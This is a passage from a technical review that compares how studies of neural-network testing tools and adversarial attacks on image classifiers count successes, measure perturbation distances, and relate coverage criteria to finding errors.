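Khan and colleagues had to fix compilation errors in DLFuzz before they could run it. They note that DeepXplore and DLFuzz "did not work on CIFAR-10" but give no reason, so the missing results for that dataset can't be counted as failed searches.

The tools changed the images by very different amounts. On MNIST, FGSM had a 99 per cent success rate with no pixel changing by more than 0.1, while AIGENT made changes six to eight times as large and succeeded on fewer images. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the comparison would favour attacks such as FGSM, but AIGENT's success rate at that budget is unknown.

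AIGENT's advantage is in how few pixels it changes. It altered about 24 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, compared with 60 for DeepXplore, 586 for DLFuzz and all 784 for FGSM. However, FGSM and AutoAttack were run as L-infinity attacks, which limit the largest change to any pixel but not the number of pixels changed. AIGENT's lead over them is little evidence of how it compares with L0 attacks, which try to change as few pixels as possible and would be a fairer comparison. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 97 per cent success rate for the L0 attack of Papernot and colleagues, which changed about 32 MNIST pixels on average, but the networks differ, so this doesn't settle which method is better.

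The published percentages of changed pixels also exaggerate the gap on colour images because they use different denominators. On CIFAR-10, AIGENT's 0.39 per cent is 12 changes out of 3,072 colour values, while AutoAttack's 57.42 per cent is 588 changes out of 1,024 pixels. Measured against 3,072 colour values, AutoAttack's share would be 19 per cent.

AutoAttack's success rates look wrong. On ImageNet, AutoAttack succeeded on 42.3 per cent of the images and FGSM on 97 per cent, although both had the same L-infinity limit of 0.1. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two strong iterative ones, so it should rarely do worse than FGSM, which takes a single gradient step.

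The gap may come from how the methods treat images that the network already misclassifies. AutoAttack normally skips them, whereas FGSM would get credit for them. Khan and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, which tend to be poor at classifying photographs. If their CIFAR-10 network was only 57.6 per cent accurate, AutoAttack could have succeeded on every correctly classified image and still scored 57.6 per cent of the total. It would also have done so within the smallest distance in the CIFAR-10 column. Khan and colleagues don't report the networks' accuracy, so this is a guess.

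They also retrained each network on a mixture of images from all the tools and tested it on the tools' images again. AIGENT's images fooled the retrained MNIST network 48 per cent of the time, DeepXplore's 45 per cent and AutoAttack's 34 per cent. The differences may partly reflect the size of the changes, since AIGENT and DeepXplore alter individual pixels far more than AutoAttack does.

### DLFuzz and DeepXplore under two counts

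The best-known claim in this literature dates from 2018, when Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on the networks that the DeepXplore researchers had used, three LeNets for MNIST and three large ImageNet classifiers. Using 20 random images for each network, they reported that DLFuzz generated on average 338.59 per cent more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore, with 89.82 per cent smaller perturbations, and took 20.11 per cent less time per input. DLFuzz was slower on ResNet50, however, taking 16.7 seconds per input compared with 10.5 for DeepXplore.

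These totals count every input. DLFuzz can save several from one seed, while DeepXplore moves to the next seed after its first success. On two of the LeNets, DeepXplore produced 20 inputs from the 20 seeds, presumably one each, which is the most it can produce in a single pass. DLFuzz produced 47 inputs on one of these networks and 54 on the other. If the comparison counted only the seeds that yielded at least one input, DeepXplore would have scored 100 per cent on both networks, and DLFuzz could at best have tied.

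Guo and colleagues say the counts came from the same time limit, but judging by their times per input, the tools ran for different lengths of time. DeepXplore took about 14 seconds to produce 20 inputs, at 0.71 seconds each. DLFuzz took at least 26 seconds to produce 47, based on its fastest published MNIST rate. DeepXplore seems to have run out of seeds and stopped.

In 2020, Matos Júnior and colleagues reran DLFuzz and DeepXplore on LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and recorded only the first success for each seed. DLFuzz succeeded on 91.8 per cent of the seeds. DeepXplore's success rate depended on the kind of change it could make.

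| What the count measures | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | DLFuzz's ratio to DeepXplore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, one LeNet (2018) | 20 | 47 | 2.35 |
| All inputs, another LeNet (2018) | 20 | 54 | 2.70 |
| Seeds, DeepXplore with occlusion (2020) | 83.1% | 91.8% | 1.10 |
| Seeds, DeepXplore with lighting (2020) | 73.2% | 91.8% | 1.25 |
| Seeds, DeepXplore with blackout (2020) | 62.4% | 91.8% | 1.47 |

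DLFuzz still leads under the second count, but by 10 to 47 per cent instead of 135 to 170 per cent. The experiments also differ in their seeds and settings, so the different count may not be the only cause of the drop.

The claim that DLFuzz makes smaller perturbations than DeepXplore is also uncertain, because other studies measured much larger distances for DLFuzz than Guo and colleagues did. For the LeNets, Guo and colleagues report average distances of 8.26 for DeepXplore and about 0.27 to 0.28 for DLFuzz. Matos Júnior and colleagues measured 2.61 for DLFuzz in L2, and Khan and colleagues measured 2.29, which are about eight to ten times as large.

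The likely reason is the formula, which Guo and colleagues took from DeepFool. It divides the length of the change by the length of the original image. An MNIST digit has an L2 length of about 9, so a relative distance of 0.28 corresponds to an ordinary L2 distance of about 2.6. DeepXplore's 8.26 can't be a relative distance of this kind, because the largest possible L2 change between legal MNIST images is 28, about three times the length of a typical digit. The published MNIST comparison therefore seems to mix two scales.

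In the 2020 measurements, which use one formula throughout, DLFuzz's changes were 81 per cent smaller than DeepXplore's lighting changes and 48 per cent smaller than its occlusion changes, but two and a half times as large as its blackout changes.

DLFuzz's success rate on MNIST is one of the better-supported figures in this field, because two groups promoting rival tools got similar results, 91.8 and 92.4 per cent, on different networks. DeepXplore's rate varies much more between studies. Khan and colleagues report 45.7 per cent, with 60 changed pixels and an average L2 distance of 5.16. Matos Júnior and colleagues report that DeepXplore with occlusion succeeded on 83.1 per cent of seeds, at a similar L2 distance of 5.03.

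### DAEGEN's perfect score

Matos Júnior and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate DAEGEN, their own black-box tool. They allowed it 50,000 queries per seed and used the other tools' published code unchanged.

| Tool | MNIST: success | MNIST: average L2 | Driving: success | Driving: average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | 73.2% | 14.03 | 36.6% | 90.06 |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 83.1% | 5.03 | 92.7% | 60.68 |
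| DeepXplore, blackout | 62.4% | 1.04 | 7.0% | 25.77 |
| DLFuzz | 91.8% | 2.61 | – | – |
| DAEGEN | 100% | 6.69 | 100% | 7.08 |

On the Driving images, DAEGEN took 4.9 seconds per seed, compared with 8.7 to 11.0 for DeepXplore. DLFuzz couldn't run on these images.

DAEGEN had the highest success rate on both datasets. Its result on the Driving images is more impressive because it also made by far the smallest changes. Its perfect score on MNIST is weaker evidence because the search had no limit on how far it could move from the seed image. Given enough queries, a search that can keep changing pixels until two networks disagree should succeed on almost every seed. Matos Júnior and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the number of queries and the L2 distance, so seeds that needed more queries generally ended up with larger changes. If the L2 distance were limited to 3, for example,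 DAEGEN might well rank below DLFuzz on MNIST.

The average distances can also mislead because they cover only the successes. DeepXplore's blackout mode has the smallest average on MNIST, but it failed on more than a third of the seeds. If those seeds needed larger changes, leaving them out lowered the average. For example, a tool that succeeds on nine seeds at distance 1 and fails on a tenth has an average of 1. A tool that gets the same results on those nine and succeeds on the tenth at distance 11 has an average of 2, even though it did at least as well on every seed.

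DeepXplore's success rate also depended heavily on the mode it ran in. On Driving, it ranged from 7 per cent with blackout to nearly 93 per cent with occlusion. On Dave-orig, one of the three steering networks, it ranged from 0.5 to 100 per cent. A paper that ran only one of these modes could therefore have reported a very high or very low success rate for DeepXplore.

### A score that penalises transferable attacks

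On ImageNet, Matos Júnior and colleagues compared DAEGEN with SimBA and TREMBA, two black-box attacks that each work on a single target network. SimBA repeatedly adds or subtracts a small fixed pattern and checks the effect. TREMBA first uses another trained network to learn which patterns are likely to fool classifiers, then searches among those patterns. The comparison used the same 100 images and five networks for all three tools, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

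| Tool | Success in making two networks disagree | Average L2 | Average queries | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAEGEN | 99.2% | 5.90 | 949.8 | 10 h 08 min |
| TREMBA | 76.9% | 11.22 | 424.1 | 3 h 22 min |
| SimBA | 73.1% | 3.15 | 559.0 | 7 h 22 min |

(The published table labels these rows MNIST, but the surrounding text makes clear that the images came from ImageNet.)

DAEGEN's lead depends on the scoring rule, which counts an image as a success only if two networks, A and B, give different outputs for it. DAEGEN queries both networks during its search and tries to make their outputs differ. SimBA and TREMBA use only network A during theirs. Matos Júnior and colleagues then ran the resulting image on network B to check whether its output differed from A's.

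Suppose both networks correctly classify a photograph as a duck, and an attack makes A call it a goose. If B still says duck, the attack counts as a success. If B also says goose, it doesn't, even though the attack has fooled both networks. If an attack fooled A on 95 of 100 images, and B gave the same wrong answer on 20 of those, it would score 75 per cent. Scores therefore fall most for attacks whose images transfer well to other networks, and TREMBA's method relies on transfer.

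The results for individual pairs fit this explanation. When TREMBA attacked VGG16, it scored 90.9 per cent with MobileNetV2 as the second network but only 48.6 per cent with VGG19, a close relative of VGG16. If only successful attacks counted, TREMBA must have fooled VGG16 on at least 90.9 per cent of the images, and nearly half of those successes did not count with VGG19 because it gave the same answer as VGG16. When TREMBA attacked VGG19 with VGG16 as the second network, it scored 44.5 per cent. DAEGEN scored 97.7 per cent on this pair, which was also its lowest result.

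Similar networks are harder for any tool to separate, as Pei and colleagues found with altered copies of LeNet-1. DeepXplore needed an average of 18.7 steps when the copies differed by four filters per layer, fewer than when they differed by one. When the copies differed in training time, it needed an average of 453.8 steps for a difference of five epochs (passes through the training data) and 210 for a difference of 40.

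Matos Júnior and colleagues compare how well DAEGEN, SimBA and TREMBA find differences between two networks, and acknowledge that SimBA and TREMBA "were not designed for that purpose". The comparison is reasonable for someone who wants to find such differences, but it doesn't show that DAEGEN is better at finding adversarial examples for one network. The paper gives no single-network success rates.

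### Random samples within a fixed radius

A newer comparison comes closer to the standard definition. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) presents MuL2, a tool that starts from many correctly classified seeds and samples random points at a fixed L2 distance r from each. It moves out-of-range pixel values back into range. It also discards any misclassified sample that lies within r of another seed with a different label, since the correct class there is uncertain.

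Few tools automatically check the label condition. In 20-minute runs with 1,000 seeds and large radii, such a check removed 279 of 15,573 reported errors (1.8%) on LeNet-1 and 342 of 12,098 (2.8%) on LeNet-5. It may have missed others, because it can only detect violations near images it already has.

Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 with three other tools. They counted the misclassified samples and the different confusions, such as a 3 taken for an 8 or a 3 taken for a 5, but neither count is a success rate per seed.

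MuL2 found more errors than DeepConcolic when each tool had ten hours and the same 100 MNIST seeds. However, the tools counted different things, because DeepConcolic may report a pair of generated inputs that are close to each other but not tied to a seed. The distance limits also differed, at 3 in L2 for MuL2 and 3 in L-infinity for DeepConcolic. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, the L-infinity limit would not exclude any inputs, since no pixel could change by more than 1.

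On LeNet-5, with ten seeds, MuL2 found fewer kinds of confusion than DeepHunter at a radius of 9 and more at 9.5. It needed a radius of 11 to find more errors in total. These radii exceed the typical distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of another class, but the samples Downing and Bultan print at 9.5 are still readable because random noise seldom turns one digit into another. DeepHunter levelled off after about five minutes, while MuL2 kept finding new confusions.

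DeepRover is a black-box attack that normally drops a seed once it has broken it. Downing and Bultan instead ran it in a loop on 2,000 ImageNet seeds, choosing one at random each time, with an L2 radius of 4 and two hours for each tool. MuL2 found more errors and more kinds of confusion than DeepRover. But a random sampler can collect many errors from a few seeds next to a class boundary, while an attack spends many queries on seeds that are hard to break, so DeepRover could easily have broken more of the 2,000 seeds.

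The number of errors found can differ widely between two networks even when a similar share of seeds can be broken on both. Using random noise with a radius of 4 and the same 1,000 seeds, MuL2 found 10,798 errors on LeNet-1 in two hours, about 19 times as many as the 554 it found on LeNet-5. In the 2020 comparison, DLFuzz, a directed search with no firm budget, broke 93.3 per cent of the seeds on that study's LeNet-1 and 92.9 per cent on its LeNet-5.

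### The 2022 comparative study

All these head-to-head results come from people testing their own tools. Ahuja and colleagues had no new tool to promote, and they call their 2022 paper a first comparative study of testing techniques for deep learning. But they reviewed differential, combinatorial and adversarial testing without running them, so their paper reports no success rates for DeepXplore or any attack.

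They ran two other kinds of test on MNIST. The first changed the images. A network with 99.26 per cent accuracy on the normal test set fell to 96.23 per cent with rotations of up to 30 degrees, 74.99 per cent with 60 and 57.04 per cent with 90. Shifting the digits by up to half the image reduced its accuracy to 17 per cent, though a shift that large may push much of a digit out of the frame. Training on rotated images brought accuracy back to 98.45 per cent at 90 degrees. (The row labels in two of the tables for combined changes appear to be swapped, since they show the network doing better on altered images than the text describes.)

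The second kind, mutation testing, damages the network instead of the image. For example, inverting the activations of 10 per cent of the neurons lowered accuracy to 32.04 per cent. Mutation testing can show whether a test set is good enough to expose a damaged network, but it produces no adversarial examples. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the techniques complement one another. That is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two tools that search for the same thing.

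### The comparisons side by side

In this table, a study enforces the standard definition only if it uses correctly classified seeds and limits every tool to the same distance budget.

| Study | Networks | Norm and budget | Denominator | Result | Standard definition enforced? | Tested its authors' own tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* | Six, for traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | Bounds on each pixel; widths not reported | None; all violations | Batch fuzzer 1.5 to 4.2 times the stand-in | Partly: budget yes, correct seeds not reported | Yes |
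| Downing and Bultan | An MNIST network, LeNet-5, ResNet50 | L2 of 3, up to 11, and 4 for MuL2 | None; all errors and kinds of confusion | MuL2 ahead of DeepConcolic and DeepRover; ahead of DeepHunter only at large radii | Only against DeepRover | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Small, fully connected networks | Different for each tool | All images | MNIST: FGSM 99.0%, AutoAttack 98.4%, DLFuzz 92.4%, AIGENT 72.0 to 91.4%, DeepXplore 45.7% | No | Yes |
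| Ahuja and colleagues | MNIST classifiers | Ranges of rotation, shift, shear and zoom | All test images | Accuracy from 99.26% down to 57.04% with rotations of up to 90 degrees | No | No |
| Matos Júnior and colleagues, MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | L2 reported, no limit | Seeds | DAEGEN 100%, DLFuzz 91.8%, DeepXplore 62.4 to 83.1% | No | Yes |
| Matos Júnior and colleagues, Driving | Three steering networks | L2 reported, no limit | Seeds | DAEGEN 100%, DeepXplore 7.0 to 92.7% | No; outputs are angles | Yes |
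| Matos Júnior and colleagues, ImageNet | Five classifiers, in pairs | L2 reported, no common limit | Seeds, for each pair of networks | DAEGEN 99.2%, TREMBA 76.9%, SimBA 73.1% | No; counts disagreement | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Three LeNets, VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 | Distance reported, no limit on results | None; all inputs from 20 seeds per network | DLFuzz 338.59% more inputs than DeepXplore on average | No | Yes |

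## Do coverage-guided tools find adversarial examples that attacks miss?

Success rates don't show whether two tools break the same seeds. A tool that breaks fewer seeds than PGD would still be worth running if it broke some that PGD misses. Supporters of coverage-guided testing expect it to find such seeds, but hardly anyone has checked directly.

### The case for coverage

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *NPC* that an attack usually finds similar adversarial examples for a given input because it follows a gradient. They expect a coverage-guided tool to find more varied errors, because it looks for inputs that make the network reach its decision in a different way. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test that takes a new branch can expose a bug that no earlier test could reach. They did not test this expectation by running an attack and a coverage-guided tool side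 by side.

The clearest evidence that coverage-guided tools find adversarial examples that attacks miss would be seeds that only the coverage-guided tool breaks when both tools have the same network, distance budget and running time. Suppose PGD breaks 80 of 100 seeds and a coverage-guided tool breaks 60. All 60 may be among PGD's 80, or up to 20 of them may be new. PGD would also need a second run from new random starting points, since that alone might break a few more seeds. If the second run and the coverage-guided tool each add five seeds, using coverage has helped no more than giving PGD extra time.

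A measured gain in the variety of errors would also count, but it depends on how one measures variety. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that one can compare images by their pixels, by their position in the compressed space of another network, or by the activations they cause in the network under test. These measures can give different results because an adversarial example looks almost the same as its seed but may cause very different activations. Measuring variety by activations would also favour coverage-guided tools, because they search for new activations.

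The closest thing to direct evidence is the equivalence benchmark of Shriver and colleagues, where TensorFuzz found a violation that every attack missed. But BIM and DeepFool, which don't use coverage, also each found a violation that no other method found.

### Neuron coverage and attack success

Most of the other evidence is indirect. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, asked whether test suites with higher neuron coverage also contain more successful attacks. To activate more neurons, they gave PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack an extra term that evens out the activations within a layer. They weighted this term against the attack's own goal by a factor λ, which they set to 0 (the unchanged attack) and to powers of ten from 1 to 100,000.

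Harel-Canada and colleagues created 2,095 suites, with over 200,000 images in total, by varying the layers and attack settings on four MNIST networks, two CIFAR-10 networks and two steering networks. Each suite started from 100 random images, spread evenly over the classes. For each combination of network, attack and activation threshold, they correlated neuron coverage with the share of images the network got wrong. The 64 results divide as follows, counting a correlation as strong if its absolute value is at least 0.7.

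| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate or weak | 21 | 32 |

The other eight have no value, presumably because the success rate didn't vary.

Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that only 2 of the 64 results are strongly positive, while 33 are negative. This makes coverage look worse than it should, because they count a weak correlation only if it is negative. Of the strong correlations, two are positive and one is negative. The results also vary by network. On ResNet56, five of the eight correlations are between 0.52 and 0.59, while on DenseNet121, the other CIFAR-10 network, one is −0.83. The table is good evidence that neuron coverage doesn't reliably predict attack success, but weak evidence that it does harm.

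The average success rate fell more clearly, from 65 per cent with λ = 0 to 53 per cent with λ = 1 and 35 per cent with λ = 100,000. However, the added term competes with the attack's own objective, so another term, such as one that rewarded darker images, might also have lowered the success rate.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also measured one kind of variety, how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. A suite scores 1 if the network assigns equal numbers of images to every class, and 0 if it puts them all in one class. Only 3 of 64 results showed a strong positive link between this score and neuron coverage, and 21 were negative. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed images towards those classes. This is the opposite of what supporters of coverage expect, at least for neuron coverage.

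### Why a correlation can't settle the question

A correlation across suites uses only the total number of successes in each suite, so it can't show whether one suite breaks seeds that another misses. Suppose three suites start from the same ten seeds, with neuron coverage of 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and break nine, seven and five seeds. The correlation between coverage and success is −1, whichever seeds each suite breaks. If the first suite breaks seeds 1 to 9 and the third breaks seeds 1 to 5, the third suite's higher coverage has added nothing. If the third instead breaks seeds 1 to 4 and seed 10, it has found an adversarial example for the one seed that the first suite missed.

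The totals also leave out which wrong class the network chooses, so they miss the kinds of confusion that Downing and Bultan counted.

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation, not causation. They don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, but they warn against making it the objective of a search. Their code is public, so someone could run each attack with and without the coverage term on the same seeds, and list the seeds that yield adversarial examples only when the term is included.

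### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test suites. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 networks. They then measured the standard test set's coverage of each network under eight criteria and compared it with four robustness scores. Three were versions of CLEVER, which estimates a distance from an image within which no adversarial examples exist.

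Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of networks that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of −0.2 means that the measures agree on 40 per cent of the pairs. For neuron coverage and CLEVER, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation was a weak one on CIFAR-10, between CLEVER and a criterion that counts unusually high activations.

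Dong and colleagues also checked whether retraining on new images that raised coverage more made networks more robust. They found no link, apart from a negative one for a single criterion on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, likewise reports that retraining on data with increasing coverage doesn't steadily improve a network.

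These results are a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign that a network is safe. But they have little bearing on whether coverage-guided tools find different errors than attacks do, because all the adversarial examples Dong and colleagues used came from attacks.

### Do finer criteria do better?

One reply is that neuron coverage is too crude, since a few images can activate most of a network's neurons. Xie, Li and colleagues proposed neuron path coverage, which considers only the neurons that contributed most to a decision. They trace these neurons through the layers for every training image, group similar paths, and measure how much the paths of new tests differ from the grouped paths.

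For suites of 500 images, one version of path coverage had an average correlation of 0.87 with the evenness of the predicted classes. Neuron coverage had a correlation of exactly zero on every network, perhaps because all the suites had reached the same coverage. With 100 images, the average correlation for path coverage was 0.61, and on one network it was slightly negative. These results partly answer Harel-Canada and colleagues' finding about variety. But their modified attacks produced the suites, and path coverage only scored them afterwards, so we don't know whether a search guided by path coverage would find more varied errors.

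*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), by Yuan and colleagues, proposes a criterion called NLC, which measures how strongly the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together. It averages the absolute covariances within each layer, including each neuron's own variance, and sums these averages across layers. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of them. On ResNet50, under a criterion that divides each neuron's range into ten sections, the real images added 8.89 per cent coverage and the noisy copies added 40.01 per cent. A fuzzer guided by that criterion could therefore do well by adding noise to a few pictures. Under NLC, the real images scored 1.03 and the copies 0.05.

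Kim and colleagues reviewed NLC in 2026 and found several problems:

- Adding tests can lower the score. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, its variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.
- Yuan and colleagues get round this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the order of the tests matters. Shuffling the same ImageNet images changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent.
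- The last layer supplies over 89 per cent of the total, so NLC measures little of what happens in the rest of the network.

Kim and colleagues also dispute that the noisy copies are less varied. The copies kept most of the full test set's variety in activations when the 100 CIFAR-10 images were chosen to represent different activation patterns, and even when they were chosen at random. This result depends on measuring variety by activations, and most people would still say that 10,000 different photographs are more varied than noisy copies of 100 photographs.

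Newer work doesn't change the conclusion about coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, calls the empirical evidence on coverage criteria generally discouraging. Kim and colleagues accept the design of another experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which the criteria guide a tool's mutations, but that experiment was meant to compare NLC with other criteria, not with attacks. Both groups tested image classifiers with architectures from 2018 or earlier, so their results may not apply to newer ones such as vision transformers.

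### Choosing tests by loss instead

Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, gave up on coverage and chose tests for their value in retraining. Their measure, first-order loss (FOL), estimates how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation budget. For an L-infinity budget, it is

FOL(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss at x′. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the gradient for two pixels is (3, −1), so the first term is 0.4. If the pixels have changed by (0.1, −0.1), the second term is also 0.4, so FOL is zero and the loss can't rise further by this estimate. If they have changed by (0.1, 0.1), FOL is 0.2. (The version for L2 budgets leaves out the second term, apparently by mistake, so it can stay above zero even when there is no room for improvement.)

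RobOT selects tests from both ends of the FOL range, or evenly across it, and retrains the network on them. Wang and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy on examples from FGSM and PGD. They report an increase of 67.02 per cent, which is 50.65 per cent more than with DeepGini, an earlier method that selects images that the network classifies with low confidence.

Wang and colleagues also built a fuzzer, FOL-Fuzz, with an objective much like DLFuzz's but with FOL in place of the neuron term. They compared it with Lee and colleagues' coverage-guided tool, ADAPT, giving both the same running time. ADAPT found about a third more adversarial examples, averaging 10,457 to FOL-Fuzz's 7,897, but retraining on them improved robustness by 24.79 per cent, compared with 39.67 per cent for FOL-Fuzz. They also noticed that ADAPT tended to produce many tests around a single seed, which casts doubt on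 the claim that coverage leads to variety. However, the robustness test was based on FGSM and PGD, which favours a fuzzer that follows the loss.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the coverage-guided tools better support. They retrained networks on examples from FGSM and PGD, then tested the networks on images from the coverage-guided tools. The table shows the networks' accuracy on those images, averaged over three ways of selecting the retraining examples.

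| Dataset | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.14% | 72.24% | 76.21% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 44.56% | 33.58% | 43.32% |
| SVHN | 34.55% | 31.00% | 24.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.44% | 13.93% | 17.64% |

On average, these figures are 19 to 26 points below the same networks' accuracy on new FGSM and PGD examples. Retraining against attacks therefore left many errors that the testing tools could still find, and Wang and colleagues conclude that examples from attacks alone are not enough.

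That is reasonable advice for retraining, but coverage may not be the reason for the gap. The networks had been trained against FGSM and PGD, so almost any other method might have done better, including an attack such as Carlini-Wagner. The testing tools may also have made larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM step was only 0.01, while Wang and colleagues list a time limit but no distance limit for DLFuzz and ADAPT. They could have distinguished between these explanations by rerunning DLFuzz and ADAPT without the neuron term and with the same distance limit as the attacks.
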